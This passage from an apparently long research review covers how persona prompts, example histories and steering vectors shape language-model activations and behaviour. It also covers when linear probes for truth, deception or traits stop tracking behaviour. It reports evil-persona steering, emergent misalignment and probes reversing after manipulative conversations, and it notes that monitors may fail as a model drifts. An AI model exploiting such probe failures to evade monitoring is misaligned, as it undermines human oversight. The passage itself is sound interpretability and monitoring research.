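Bigelow and colleagues' formula takes the number of shots as its input. They measured activations to build steering vectors, but did not measure where a history of 10 or 100 shots moved the model's activations. The good fit supports the dose claim far more directly than the readout claim, because the log odds could follow γN^(1−α) perfectly even if no fixed direction in the model tracked them.

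One of their own results seems hard to reconcile with the idea that the history simply moves the activation along one persona direction. If it did, the contrast between the two answers should keep roughly the same direction however many examples the prompt contains. They recomputed steering vectors from prompts that already contained several shots and scaled them to the same length as the vector from a single question. The new vectors had a weaker effect, and similarity to the original vector dropped abruptly when the prompt gained its first example.

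*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) studies such a change in detail, using maps instead of personas. Each prompt describes a random walk over a grid whose positions are named after fruits, and the model must work out which fruit lies two steps to the right of another. Each shot is a complete solved example with the fruits rearranged. Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters improved as the number of shots rose from 0 to 32.

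A linear probe recovered the grid's layout about equally well at every number of shots, so the model's answers did not improve because it represented the layout better. But a probe trained on prompts with several shots failed on prompts with none, and probes did worse as the difference in shot count between training and test prompts grew. As the shot count changed, the average activation moved almost at right angles to the directions that encoded the layout. Erasing those directions did more damage, relative to erasing random ones, when the prompt contained examples, which suggests that the model was using the layout more.

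This is a problem for a linear score with fixed weights. The map was equally readable at 0 shots and at 32, but the behavior was very different, so a probe for the map could not have predicted the improvement. A persona vector computed from short prompts could fail on long histories in the same way. It could measure how clearly a trait is represented but miss a change in how much the trait influences the answer. It is unknown whether persona traits behave like maps of fruit.

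Other experiments are more encouraging for the belief-dynamics account. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with a hidden state. The correct belief about the hidden state can be calculated exactly from the sequence so far. Linear probes recovered this belief from the residual stream with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer. Changing activations within the directions the probes found left the models' predictions nearly as good as before, while control changes made them considerably worse. A language model can therefore keep something like a Bayesian posterior in a linearly readable form, as the account requires. However, these beliefs were about the state of a process, not the character the model should play.

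*Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary prose as the context. After each sentence of a story, the researchers asked a model to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was, and they trained linear probes to predict the ratings from the activation at the end of the sentence. The probes predicted the ratings closely on new stories. The ratings rose and fell with the plot instead of following a smooth curve, because one sentence can carry far more evidence than another. Messages in ordinary conversations are just as uneven, so a score from activations may be a better guide to the model's behavior than the number of messages.

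Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, came closest to fitting the formula and measuring activations in the same experiment. Llama-3.1-8B read random walks over a grid or a ring of words, and the researchers fitted the share of valid next steps with the same growth term, γN^(1−α), where N is now the length of the context. They added a floor p₀ and a ceiling q:

p = p₀ + (q − p₀)·sigmoid(b + γN^(1−α))

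They report that the internal geometry and the behavior changed together as the context grew. The evidence is mostly visual. In a two-dimensional projection of the activations, the ring was only partly visible after 200 tokens but was clear after 1,400. Their numerical measure rose from 0.785 to 0.828, with a spread of 0.076, although it should fall as neighboring words move closer together. The causal evidence is stronger. Steering along the difference between grid and ring contexts recovered 45% of the difference in the model's preferences, and steering the other way reversed the effect.

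None of these studies projected activations onto a persona vector while examples of the persona accumulated. Researchers could easily add this to Bigelow and colleagues' design by recording the projection s just before the model answers at each of the 25 history lengths, then plotting the log odds against s. They would need to use a layer low enough that the result isn't true by construction. If the points for short and long histories fell on one line, the projection could replace γN^(1−α) in the formula, and it could also account for differences between histories of the same length. If each length had its own line, the number of examples would still predict the average behavior, but a score computed from the activations would need to be recalibrated as the history grew.

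## Whether prompts act like added vectors and whether their effects add up

In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, steering and examples each add a term to the log odds, so a strong enough vector could change the probability of an answer as much as a long history does. But two histories that give the same probability may work very differently inside the model. The formula also doesn't cover two persona prompts, or a persona and a task, in the same context. Researchers have studied these cases by replacing prompts with vectors and by combining two prompts or two vectors.

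### Compressing examples into one vector

The idea that a vector can replace part of a prompt comes from research on learning from examples. In 2023, Hendel and colleagues gave models a few worked examples, such as countries paired with their capitals, and recorded the activation at the prompt's last token in a middle layer. They then inserted that activation at the same place while the model processed a new country without examples. The model often answered as if it had read the examples. *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (2025) describes their account as the model compressing the examples into a task vector θ, then computing its answer to a query x as f(x; θ). The function vectors that Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024 serve the same purpose but combine the average outputs of a few attention heads. According to *Revisiting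 the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), such vectors can make a model perform many kinds of task even when the prompt contains no information about them.

Later work found tasks that a single vector can't represent. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) analyzes a simplified transformer in which the examples determine a matrix W that turns a query x into an answer y. A task vector can produce only a rank-one matrix, W = u zᵀ, which turns every query into a multiple of the same vector u. If the task must turn x into y and y into x, both answers are multiples of u, so y = cx and x = cy for some number c. Then c² = 1, so y can only be x or −x.

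The same limit appeared in Llama-7B with ten examples. Task vectors worked well for a mapping or its inverse, but on tasks that combined the two they were right only about half the time, which is chance level. Prompts containing the actual examples often still worked. This limit might affect a persona whose response depends on the request in a more complicated way, but it would not affect a trait that only makes some words more likely.

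A task vector may also stop changing while behavior is still shifting. *Assessing the Limits* used 10 to 100 examples of partial orders, relations like "divides" among whole numbers. The task vectors formed fairly separate clusters up to about 30 examples and overlapped after that. This evidence is weak because it comes from a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances. But if persona histories work similarly, a vector recorded after 30 shots would look much like one recorded after 100, even though the log odds in Bigelow and colleagues' fits keep rising.

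### When a prompt equals constant steering

For a long answer, the vector has to reproduce the prompt's effect at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte worked out what this requires. Let Δ_i be the prompt's effect at answer token i, measured as before by comparing the same answer's activations with and without the prompt. Ordinary steering adds the same vector αv at every token, so it matches the prompt at that layer only if

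Δ_i = αv for every i

All the differences must therefore lie along one direction and have the same size. But their sizes vary. For example, the sycophancy prompt's effect was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, and Heyman and Vandeputte saw similar patterns for other traits and models.

They proposed a replacement that keeps one direction per layer but calculates the strength separately for each token:

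h_i → h_i + α·max(0, w·h_i + b)·v

They trained w, b and v to imitate the activations that the prompt produces. The size of the push is a linear function of the token's own activation when w·h_i + b is positive, and zero otherwise.

The next table compares this method with constant steering on the traits of evil, sycophancy and hallucination, each scored from 0 to 100. Stronger steering makes answers less coherent, so each score comes from the steering strength at which the answers were as coherent as the prompted ones.

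| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Persona prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

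Steering with the usual persona vector, a difference of means, produces less than half the prompt's trait score in every model. When steering is confined to one layer, setting the strength separately for each token scores 9 to 25 points higher than using a trained constant vector. This advantage remains when answers are allowed to become less coherent. At a coherence of 80 out of 100, token-specific strengths raise the score in Llama-3.2-3B from 79.3 to 91.1.

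Steering at every layer matches or beats the prompt in most cases, and constant strengths then work about as well as token-specific ones. Each layer has its own vector, so this is far from adding a single vector. The result also shows that steering can match a prompt's behavior without matching its effect token by token. Heyman and Vandeputte found that single-layer steering left activations at the steered layer further from the prompted ones than no steering did. In later layers, the steered activations became closer to the prompted ones than unsteered activations were, which suggests that the model partly corrects for the mismatch.

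Two wordings of the same persona instruction also produce different activations, and that difference is a rough baseline for how closely steering can be expected to match a prompt. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, token-specific steering at all layers matched the prompted activations more closely than an equivalent prompt did from layer 10 onward.

A single direction is a reasonable approximation for these traits but not for every instruction. On instructions about format, such as how many sections to include, steering at one layer with a constant strength was little better than no steering in three of four models. Varying the strength by token raised the success rate to 55–66%, compared with 62–86% for the prompt. For several types of instruction, training barely reduced the difference between steered and prompted activations, which suggests that one direction wasn't enough. Some of these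 instructions also take a number, and a single vector for "include sections" can't specify whether the user wants two or three.

### Steering a single token

Steering every answer token also differs from prompting in that a prompt acts only through text before the answer. Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked in *One Token Can Be Enough* whether changing one existing token could have the same effect on attention as adding a token to the prompt.

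For a single attention head, steering an existing token can have the same effect as adding a prompt token. Suppose that when the model writes a particular word, the existing token has attention weight 3 and value x, and the added token would have weight 1 and value y, before the softmax scales the weights to sum to one. Together the two tokens contribute 3x + y with a total weight of 4, which is exactly what a single token with weight 4 and value (3x + y)/4 would contribute. Steering can turn the existing token into this one as long as some change to its activation alters its key but not its value, so that its weight can be adjusted independently.

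However, the weights 3 and 1 apply to only one query. At another word, the existing token might have weight 1 and the prompt token weight 5, so the same steering vector would give the wrong result. Zhu and Zhu prove that the vector still matches the prompt's effect if the query changes only in certain directions, and that the error is otherwise at most proportional to the query's distance from those directions. One prompt token rules out one or two directions, and longer prompts generally rule out more. In Llama-3.1-8B, where each head's queries and keys have 128 numbers, a persona prompt of 127 tokens could rule out every direction.

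Measurements in OLMo 3 7B agreed with the theory. As the prompt grew longer, fewer directions preserved the match and the errors in attention output tended to grow. The proof covers one layer with everything else held fixed, and Zhu and Zhu point out that it doesn't establish equivalence when a model generates text freely.

Their behavioral results are more favorable to steering. They steered with ordinary difference-of-means vectors, starting at the prompt's last token and stopping after one or five tokens. Across four Qwen and OLMo models and five tasks, this brief steering often kept much of the control gained by steering the whole answer, with less damage to the model's general abilities. It even affected whether the model put its final answer in a box after long mathematical reasoning.

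The effect could persist through the cached keys and values of the steered token, or through the words the model wrote as a result. In one example, steering the last prompt token led the model to begin with "Sorry" and continue with a refusal. Once "Sorry" is in the context, a refusal is likely even if no trace of the vector remains. Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't distinguish these explanations. Feeding the opening words of a steered answer to an unsteered model would show how much of the effect the words alone can produce.

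### Adding a persona to a task

Many role prompts combine a persona with a task, in the form "As X, do Y". Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested whether the two parts have additive effects on the model's activations. The design uses four prompts for each combination, for example:

- baseline: as a thoughtful person, give advice to someone facing a difficult decision;
- persona only: as Karl Marx, give the same advice;
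- task only: as a thoughtful person, write a haiku about Monday mornings;
- both: as Karl Marx, write the haiku.

Let h_B, h_X, h_Y and h_XY be the activations for these prompts at the same layer and position. The persona's effect is h_X − h_B and the task's effect is h_Y − h_B. If the effects add, the activation for the combined prompt should be

h_B + (h_X − h_B) + (h_Y − h_B) = h_X + h_Y − h_B

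The interaction is the difference between the real activation and this prediction:

interaction = h_XY − h_X − h_Y + h_B

Xu replaced the real activation with the prediction while the model processed the combined prompt, then measured how much the model's probabilities changed over a ten-token continuation. The change is given as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For a choice between two words that starts at 50–50, moving to 63–37 gives a KL of about 0.03, while a KL of 3 requires odds of more than 1,000 to 1.

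The table gives the median KL in Gemma-2-2B for 12 combinations of four personas (Warren Buffett, Karl Marx, Yoda and Maya Angelou) and three tasks.

| Position of the replaced activation | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.0004 | 0.033 | 0.371 |
| First answer token | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.049 |
| Second answer token | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.060 |

The prediction is very accurate in early layers but less accurate in later ones. At the last prompt token, the KL reaches 1.371 by layer 18. Two Qwen models showed a similar pattern. So did a larger set of 48 combinations with longer personas, such as a chef who had run three Michelin-starred kitchens. In that set, the median KL at Gemma's last prompt token was 0.072 at layer 10 and 0.229 at layer 14.

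The activations are less additive than the KL indicates. At layer 14 on the smaller set, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual joint effects was 0.874 at the last prompt token. That is an angle of about 29 degrees, so the interaction must be at least 49% as long as the joint effect. Xu suggests that normalization in the next layer may absorb some of the difference, but did not test this.

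A simpler explanation is that one token's activation doesn't matter much in an early layer. The full persona text is still in the prompt, and every later layer can attend to it again through the cache. If so, even a bad prediction there would barely change the output, and the KL would rise with depth because fewer layers remain to correct the error.

Xu's test of longer answers supports this explanation. Xu counted how many of 24 answers contained at least one expression typical of the persona, such as "single point of failure" for a software engineer.

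| Condition | Answers with a persona expression |
|---|---|
| Persona and task prompt, unchanged | 16 of 24 |
| Activation replaced by the additive prediction | 14 of 24 |
| Persona's effect subtracted from the activation | 15 of 24 |
| Task alone, without the persona text | 1 of 24 |

Both interventions were at layer 14 of the last prompt token. The additive prediction preserves the persona, but so does subtracting the persona's effect, so the first result isn't evidence that the effects add. The KL results need the same control, but Xu reports no KL for a substitution that leaves out the persona's effect. Without it, we can't tell how much of the low KL in early layers comes from additivity.

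Xu's personas were all cooperative, and a hostile one can interact far more strongly with the request. The evil persona that reversed Gemma-3-27B's probe scores in Gilg and colleagues' experiment changed the gap between harmful and benign requests by 5.67, more than the original gap of 4.52. If the persona's and request's effects were additive, the gap would not have changed. A software engineer persona and a request for a haiku can probably combine with much less interaction.

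### Why the vector cannot replace the persona text

Xu also tested whether the predicted activation could replace the persona text. The test prompt kept the task but described the writer only as a thoughtful person. Its output had a KL divergence of 3.05 from the full persona prompt's output. Inserting the additive prediction at layer 14 of the last prompt token reduced the divergence by only 7%, to 2.84. Inserting it at several layers at once gave values between 2.81 and 3.04.

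Non-additivity explains little of this failure. When Xu inserted the exact activation from the full persona prompt, the KL fell only to 2.64. Even a perfect formula for combining persona and task at this site would therefore have closed only 13% of the gap.

Attention explains the rest, because a model with the full prompt can attend to every persona token, at every layer, as it writes each new word. It can use "Michelin-starred" for one word and "seasonal ingredients" for another. When the prompt has no persona, the model's cache has no such tokens. An activation inserted at the last prompt token can affect later words only through that token's own keys and values above the insertion layer, and through the words already written.

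This is compatible with Zhu and Zhu's finding that steering one token is often enough, because a vector can make an answer polite without supplying a persona's details, such as a chef's career. Zhu and Zhu tested for a broad behavior, such as refusal or politeness, and chose the strength that worked best. Xu inserted activations at their natural size and measured whether the model reproduced the probabilities of the persona's exact words.

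### Changing the cache directly

If a persona works mainly through cached keys and values, replacing them should transfer the persona more successfully. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried this in Llama-3.1-8B in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*. They began an answer under a prompt for a terse emergency nurse, then replaced the cache at each step with one from an answer written as Priya, an anxious recent graduate of a coding bootcamp. The user always asked why a sourdough starter had died.

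The researchers projected activations at layer 28 onto ten dimensions that distinguish personas and scored whether the results were closer to Priya or to the nurse, with positive scores meaning closer to Priya. They also counted phrases typical of Priya, such as "bootcamp" and "oh no", and divided the number of different words by the total number of words, a ratio that falls when the text is repetitive.

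| Layers replaced | Score at layer 28 | Priya's phrases per 100 words | Different words / total words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +3.96 | 24.8 | 0.65 |
| 9–20 | +3.83 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 21–31 | +4.09 | 10.5 | 0.39 |

The three scores are almost the same, but the texts differ. Replacing layers 21–31 gave the highest score, but also the fewest of Priya's phrases and the most repetition. Replacing the whole cache produced strings such as "three months, three months, three months". A persona score computed from these activations could not have predicted which answers would be readable.

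The sign of the score still separated success from failure in this experiment, but differences among the high scores were not informative. Replacing only layers 1–8 gave a score of −1.38 and almost none of Priya's phrases, and scrambling the order of the cached tokens had similar results. Sun and colleagues also report a cosine measure of how closely the cached values match Priya's, but this is less informative because the match is exact by construction in the replaced layers.

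The borrowed cache contained Priya's own earlier words, which alone might have caused the shift. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a control in which both caches contained the same answer tokens and only the system prompts differed. The scores were again positive when they replaced the middle layers (+3.60), the late layers (+2.42) or the whole cache (+2.83), so the persona prompt must account for at least part of the effect.

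Mixing the two caches had an effect far from proportional to the share of Priya's keys and values. In layers 9–20, full replacement produced 15.5 of her phrases per 100 words, so a proportional effect would give 3.9 at 25% and 7.8 at 50%. The measured rates were 0.6 and 3.2. The effects of replacing different layers came closer to adding up. Replacing layers 9–12, 13–16 and 17–20 separately produced 0.51, 5.61 and 6.22 phrases per 100 words. These sum to 12.3, compared with 15.5 for replacing all twelve layers together.

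These comparisons rest on ten answers of at most 50 tokens per condition, so a few phrases could change them considerably. The study also covers only one question and one pair of personas, chosen because they were unusually far apart. Many of Priya's phrases are hesitations and apologies, so it is hard to tell her manner of speaking from text that is becoming incoherent.

Sun and colleagues also show why steering a late layer has to continue throughout the answer. After each push at layer 24 or 28, the activation moved back about as far over the next step, in nearly the opposite direction. One would expect this from the architecture, because the next token starts from its own embedding and a push at layer 28 doesn't change the cache of the layers below. A persona prompt, by contrast, adds keys and values to the cache at every layer.

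### Adding two traits

Researchers can also steer along two persona vectors at once and compare the result with steering along each alone. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors for both ends of the Big Five personality dimensions in Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness scores on a questionnaire rewritten as practical scenarios. When the compassionate vector was subtracted instead, agreeableness fell and extraversion stayed high.

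In a more careful test, Feng and colleagues held the outgoing vector at strength 1 and varied the strength of the compassionate vector. The table also shows their results for the compassionate vector alone, which come from a separate experiment that used the same kind of judge scores.

| Compassionate strength | Compassion, steered alone | Compassion, with outgoing at 1 | Extraversion, with outgoing at 1 |
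|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 71.8 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| 0 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 85.0 |
| 1 | 95.9 | 96.2 | 85.6 |
| 2 | 97.1 | 98.4 | 86.1 |

Extraversion barely changed as the compassionate vector's coefficient rose from −1 to 2. If the judge's scores are treated as probabilities, extraversion rose by 0.15 in log odds and compassion by 2.36, so the unintended effect was about 6% of the intended one. Feng and colleagues found similar results at five neighboring layers and concluded that the two vectors are causally independent.

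However, small side effects on extraversion don't show that the effects on compassion add up. If those effects added up, the compassionate vector would change compassion by the same amount with and without the outgoing vector. At strength 1, the gains are almost the same, at 5.1 and 5.2 points. But at strength −1, compassion falls by 19.0 points without the outgoing vector and only 5.7 points with it (1.35 and 0.56 in log odds). The outgoing vector more than halves the drop, even though it hardly affects compassion by itself. The two columns come from different experiments, but a difference in scale is unlikely to explain this result, because the score for the outgoing vector alone is 85.0 in both.

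Zeng and colleagues tested many more combinations, 171 trait pairs in Qwen3-8B. They applied both vectors at strength 2.5 and compared each trait's score with its score when only that trait was steered. They called a pair constructive if both traits stayed at 50 or above and neither lost more than 20 points. In a dominant pair, one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other lost more than 20 points, and in a destructive pair, both lost more than 20. They found 64 constructive, 67 dominant and 40 destructive pairs.

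The outcome depended on whether the model already showed the traits without steering. Zeng and colleagues call a trait natural if its unsteered score is at least 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points. A steerable trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points.

| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
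| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Feng and colleagues' main example, which paired compassion with outgoing, was a favorable case for combining traits, and this helps reconcile their results with the audit. Compassion looks like a natural trait, since it scored 90.8 without steering and gained only 5.1 points at strength 1, while outgoing was clearly steerable. No pair of this kind was destructive in the audit. Feng and colleagues also used weaker steering, although strengths aren't strictly comparable between models.

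The audit shows that a user can't count on two persona vectors working together, but it doesn't directly test whether their effects add. Suppose each of two traits starts at log odds of −3, its own vector adds 5, and the other trait's vector subtracts 2.5. Each trait reaches log odds of 2, or 88%, when steered alone, but only −0.5, or 38%, when both are steered together. The audit would label this pair destructive even though the effects add exactly. Testing additivity would require measuring each trait while steering along only the other trait's vector, and the three labels don't take that measurement into account.

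Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) developed a linear theory of such combinations in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They assume that, for small enough pushes to the activation, a trait's score rises in proportion to how far the activation moves along that trait's direction, with an error that grows at most as the square of the push's size. They prove that two traits can be expressed together if their directions are perpendicular or partly aligned, but not if they point partly against each other.

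The impossibility result depends on holding the first vector at a fixed strength. Take two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of −0.5. At strength 1 each, every trait gains 1 from its own vector and loses 0.5 to the other, leaving half the intended effect. Doubling both strengths restores the full effect, so linearity alone doesn't rule out the combination. But the combined vector then has length 2, compared with about 1.4 for two perpendicular vectors at strength 1, so the error that Ma and colleagues allow for doubles. Traits whose vectors point in almost opposite directions would need a combined vector far too long for the theory to apply.

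Some of the 40 destructive pairs may have been steered too strongly. Each vector was already at the highest strength tested, and trait scores often fall past a certain strength. Zeng and colleagues did not include random vectors of the same length as a control. This matters because random vectors alone weakened a preference in Qwen in Kelkar and colleagues' experiments. Repeating the 40 pairs at half strength, with this control, would help distinguish conflicts between traits from damage caused by steering too strongly.

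### Adding two changes to a prompt

The broadest evidence that prompt effects add up comes from *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*. The study measures how two changes to a prompt affect the log-likelihoods that 552 language models assign to a fixed set of responses. One change adds "Let's think step by step" at the end, and the other repeats the prompt. The researchers compared the effect of making both changes with the sum of their separate effects.

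The median relative error was 6.2%. Predicted and actual changes in average log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.987 across models. Changes in test scores were also roughly additive, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 on five question-answering tests.

The relative error makes the result look better than it is, though. The researchers divided the error by the size of the change plus a term for how far each model's log-likelihoods were from the average model's, so the error isn't 6.2% of the prompt's effect. The correlations show that models with large predicted changes also had large actual changes, but they would be just as high if every actual change were half the predicted one.

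When only two answers are possible, the log odds are the difference between their log-likelihoods, so if effects add in the log-likelihoods, they also add in the log odds. But neither of the study's two prompt changes gives the model a different persona. According to the study, additivity follows when the effects of prompt changes are approximately linear. That is a safer assumption for a short added phrase than for an evil persona or a history of 200 misdeeds.

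Xu's four-prompt design could test persona prompts in the same way, with log odds in place of activations. If L is the log odds of a behavior with neither prompt (L_B), with each alone (L_X and L_Y) and with both (L_XY), the effects add when

L_XY − L_X − L_Y + L_B = 0

This test needs no direction, probe or access to the model's activations, and it would show directly whether an auditor can score a prompt clause by clause. It works best on behaviors that are neither very rare nor nearly certain, because sampling can't measure extreme log odds accurately.

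## Whether a direction keeps its meaning across conversations, wordings and models

Researchers can fit a direction on one set of prompts and use it on others only if it keeps its meaning there. If a new setting changes only the constant b or the size of the slope in the readout formula, log odds = w·h + b, the score still ranks prompts in the right order. But if the behavior depends on a different direction in the new setting, the old score might rank prompts badly or even backwards.

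### A conversation that reverses a probe

Lampinen and colleagues found such a reversal in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote yes-or-no questions about basic science and about the model's identity, with Yes as the correct answer to half of them. They gave Gemma 3 27B each question twice, once followed by Yes and once by No, as if the model had already answered, and recorded the activation at the answer token. A logistic regression then learned to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, the margin is

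margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, incorrect answer)]

summed over the questions. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe scores the incorrect answers as more factual. Anything a conversation adds equally to both answers' scores cancels in the subtraction, so a change in b alone can't make the margin negative.

The researchers first told the model it was opposite day and it should give the opposite of each real answer. After two examples, the margin on new science questions was negative. An ethics probe built the same way also reversed. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so the probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. To rule this out, the researchers retrained the factuality probe with opposite-day examples labelled by their real answers. This required a direction that stayed the same when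 an instruction reversed the model's behavior.

They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part. In one, from earlier research, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The retrained probe's margin stayed roughly the same on generic questions but became negative on questions related to the conversation. Gemma's own accuracy followed a similar pattern.

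| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The "correct" answers about consciousness are open to dispute, since they include denying that the model has subjective experience. The researchers added the chakra conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous.

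This reversal is a bigger problem for detecting lies than for predicting behavior. After the chakra conversation, the probe scored true answers low and the model stopped giving them, so the score still matched what the model would say. But the researchers had trained the probe to keep scoring true answers high on opposite day, when the model mostly gave false ones. So no single rule predicts the model's answers from the score in both cases.

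The reversal also appeared when Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of replaying one. It began about a third of the way through the model's layers, as soon as the probe could detect factuality reliably, and lasted through the later layers. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. The smallest model may follow a long conversation less well, so size itself may not be the reason. In Qwen3 14B, the researchers could reproduce only the opposite-day result. That model answered the consciousness questions at close to chance even without a conversation, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring a change.

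The effect of steering could also reverse. The researchers fitted a different direction, at the token just before the answer, to predict whether the answer would be Yes or No. With no conversation in the context, steering along this direction made Yes more likely, as intended. It still did so after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation it made No more likely. Braun had found that steering has the opposite of the intended effect on some questions within a single setting, whereas here a change of context reversed the average effect.

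The steering result doesn't show that the factuality direction influences the model's answers, because the steering used a different direction and the factuality probe is applied to an answer already given. The study also covers only a few conversations, since each one needs its own set of questions.

### Playing a role or changing a belief

Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations change to fit the role it is playing, while its underlying knowledge stays much the same. The best evidence is a scripted argument in which the model takes both sides of the debate about its own consciousness. The margin swung back and forth with the speaker, which should not have happened if the model were gradually being persuaded of one position. In another test, the researchers added one exchange in which the user reveals that the chakra conversation was an evaluation and the model criticizes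 its earlier answers. The margin on chakra questions moved a long way back toward the correct answers but did not fully recover.

Their other evidence is less decisive. A replayed conversation had about the same effect as one the model wrote, but people can also be persuaded by text they didn't write. Stories had much weaker effects than conversations. One about a civilization inside the sun changed the margin very little, and one about a language model becoming conscious changed it somewhat more. The weaker effects fit the role-play account, but a reader who knows that a story is fiction also has no reason to change their beliefs.

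Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested the question with characters whose beliefs are known to be wrong. They used 15 personas, 10 of them historical figures and 5 typical people of a period. For each, they wrote false statements the persona would have believed (for Darwin, that a luminiferous aether transmits light) and false statements on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. They then scored both kinds with a truth probe trained on ordinary true and false statements.

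Under a persona prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character in every test. For all 15 personas, the probe scored the persona's false beliefs slightly higher relative to the other falsehoods, but still far too low to count as true. A history of up to 32 biographical questions and answers had a similar but smaller effect. The model could speak as Darwin while its activations still represented Darwin's errors as false, so the truth score would be a poor predictor of what the character says.

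Changes to the model's weights could affect its representation of truth more deeply. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning on a persona's answers raised the scores of the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful examples such as bad medical advice makes a model misbehave broadly, raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities and their perpetrators by 0.28. It also rotated the truth direction, and probes trained before and after the change had a cosine similarity of about 0.58.

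A larger rotation did not mean a larger change in what the model treated as true. Open Character Training, a multi-stage method for training a character into the weights, rotated the truth direction further (cosine similarity of 0.40) but raised the persona's false beliefs by only about 0.12. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on each model altered by either method, but could keep the original probe for persona prompts and example histories, which do not change the weights.

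Even the chat format affected the original probe, which the researchers had trained on plain text. When the statements appeared in a chat, the probe ranked true ones above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. At layer 56, the format shifted all the scores without changing the direction that separated true from false, so only b changed. The researchers therefore compared differences between scores instead of the scores themselves.

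Several differences could explain why the persona prompts had so little effect on the truth probe while the chakra conversation reversed one. The prompts describe a character and the limits of the character's knowledge, while the conversation argues for the false claims at length. A prompt to play Darwin is also an obvious pretense, like the stories that barely moved Gemma's margin, whereas the conversation presents the claims as the assistant's own. The models and probes differed too. A useful next test would be to give Llama a long history in which Darwin states his mistaken beliefs, then repeat it with the same statements attributed to the assistant. If the truth score reversed only in the second version, the content of the history couldn't be the whole explanation.

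### The same direction under another persona

Researchers usually compute trait vectors from a model acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* recomputed them under persona prompts and found that the direction for a trait, such as assertiveness, differed noticeably between personas. The differences were consistent across traits and personas, and they corresponded to differences in how steering changed behavior and how well probes worked. A vector from the default assistant may therefore become less reliable as the model drifts from that role, which is when a monitor would be most useful.

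The preference direction that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma-3-27B kept its meaning better. Their probe, trained on the default assistant, predicted the evil persona's choices only weakly. But when they trained a separate probe on each of seven personas and tested it on the other six, the probes predicted choices better in all 42 combinations than assuming that both personas had the same preferences would have. Each probe was still biased toward the persona it was trained on.

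Gilg and colleagues found that steering along the default assistant's preference direction worked under every persona they tried. They added the vector to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's, then reversed the signs. Averaged over six personas, the probability of choosing a task rose from about 0.05 when they steered against it to about 0.95 when they steered toward it. For the default assistant, it rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. In log odds, these increases are about 5.9 and 9.2, so the average slope was roughly a third smaller under the other personas. The comparison is approximate because the probabilities are so close to 0 and 1.

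The direction seems to represent how good a task is by the current character's standards. In open-ended answers, steering along it made the evil persona more evil but did not measurably change how evil the default assistant was. A researcher could use a direction found with one persona to influence which task the model picks under another, but it would not measure harm consistently across personas.

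*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) tried to make probes generalize better by limiting what they can learn. The researchers prompted Llama 3.2-3B to play eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and also included its default persona. They averaged the activations for each persona and found the three directions along which the personas differed most. They trained probes on an answer's projections onto these three directions instead of its full activation. For sycophancy, they did the same with personas such as a flatterer and a blunt advisor.

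They trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on others, using five datasets for deception and five for sycophancy. The persona coordinates improved performance for most pairs of different training and test sets. The largest gains came where ordinary probes had transferred badly, while some pairs that already worked well got worse. Combining both kinds of persona also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy. Results in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were broadly similar.

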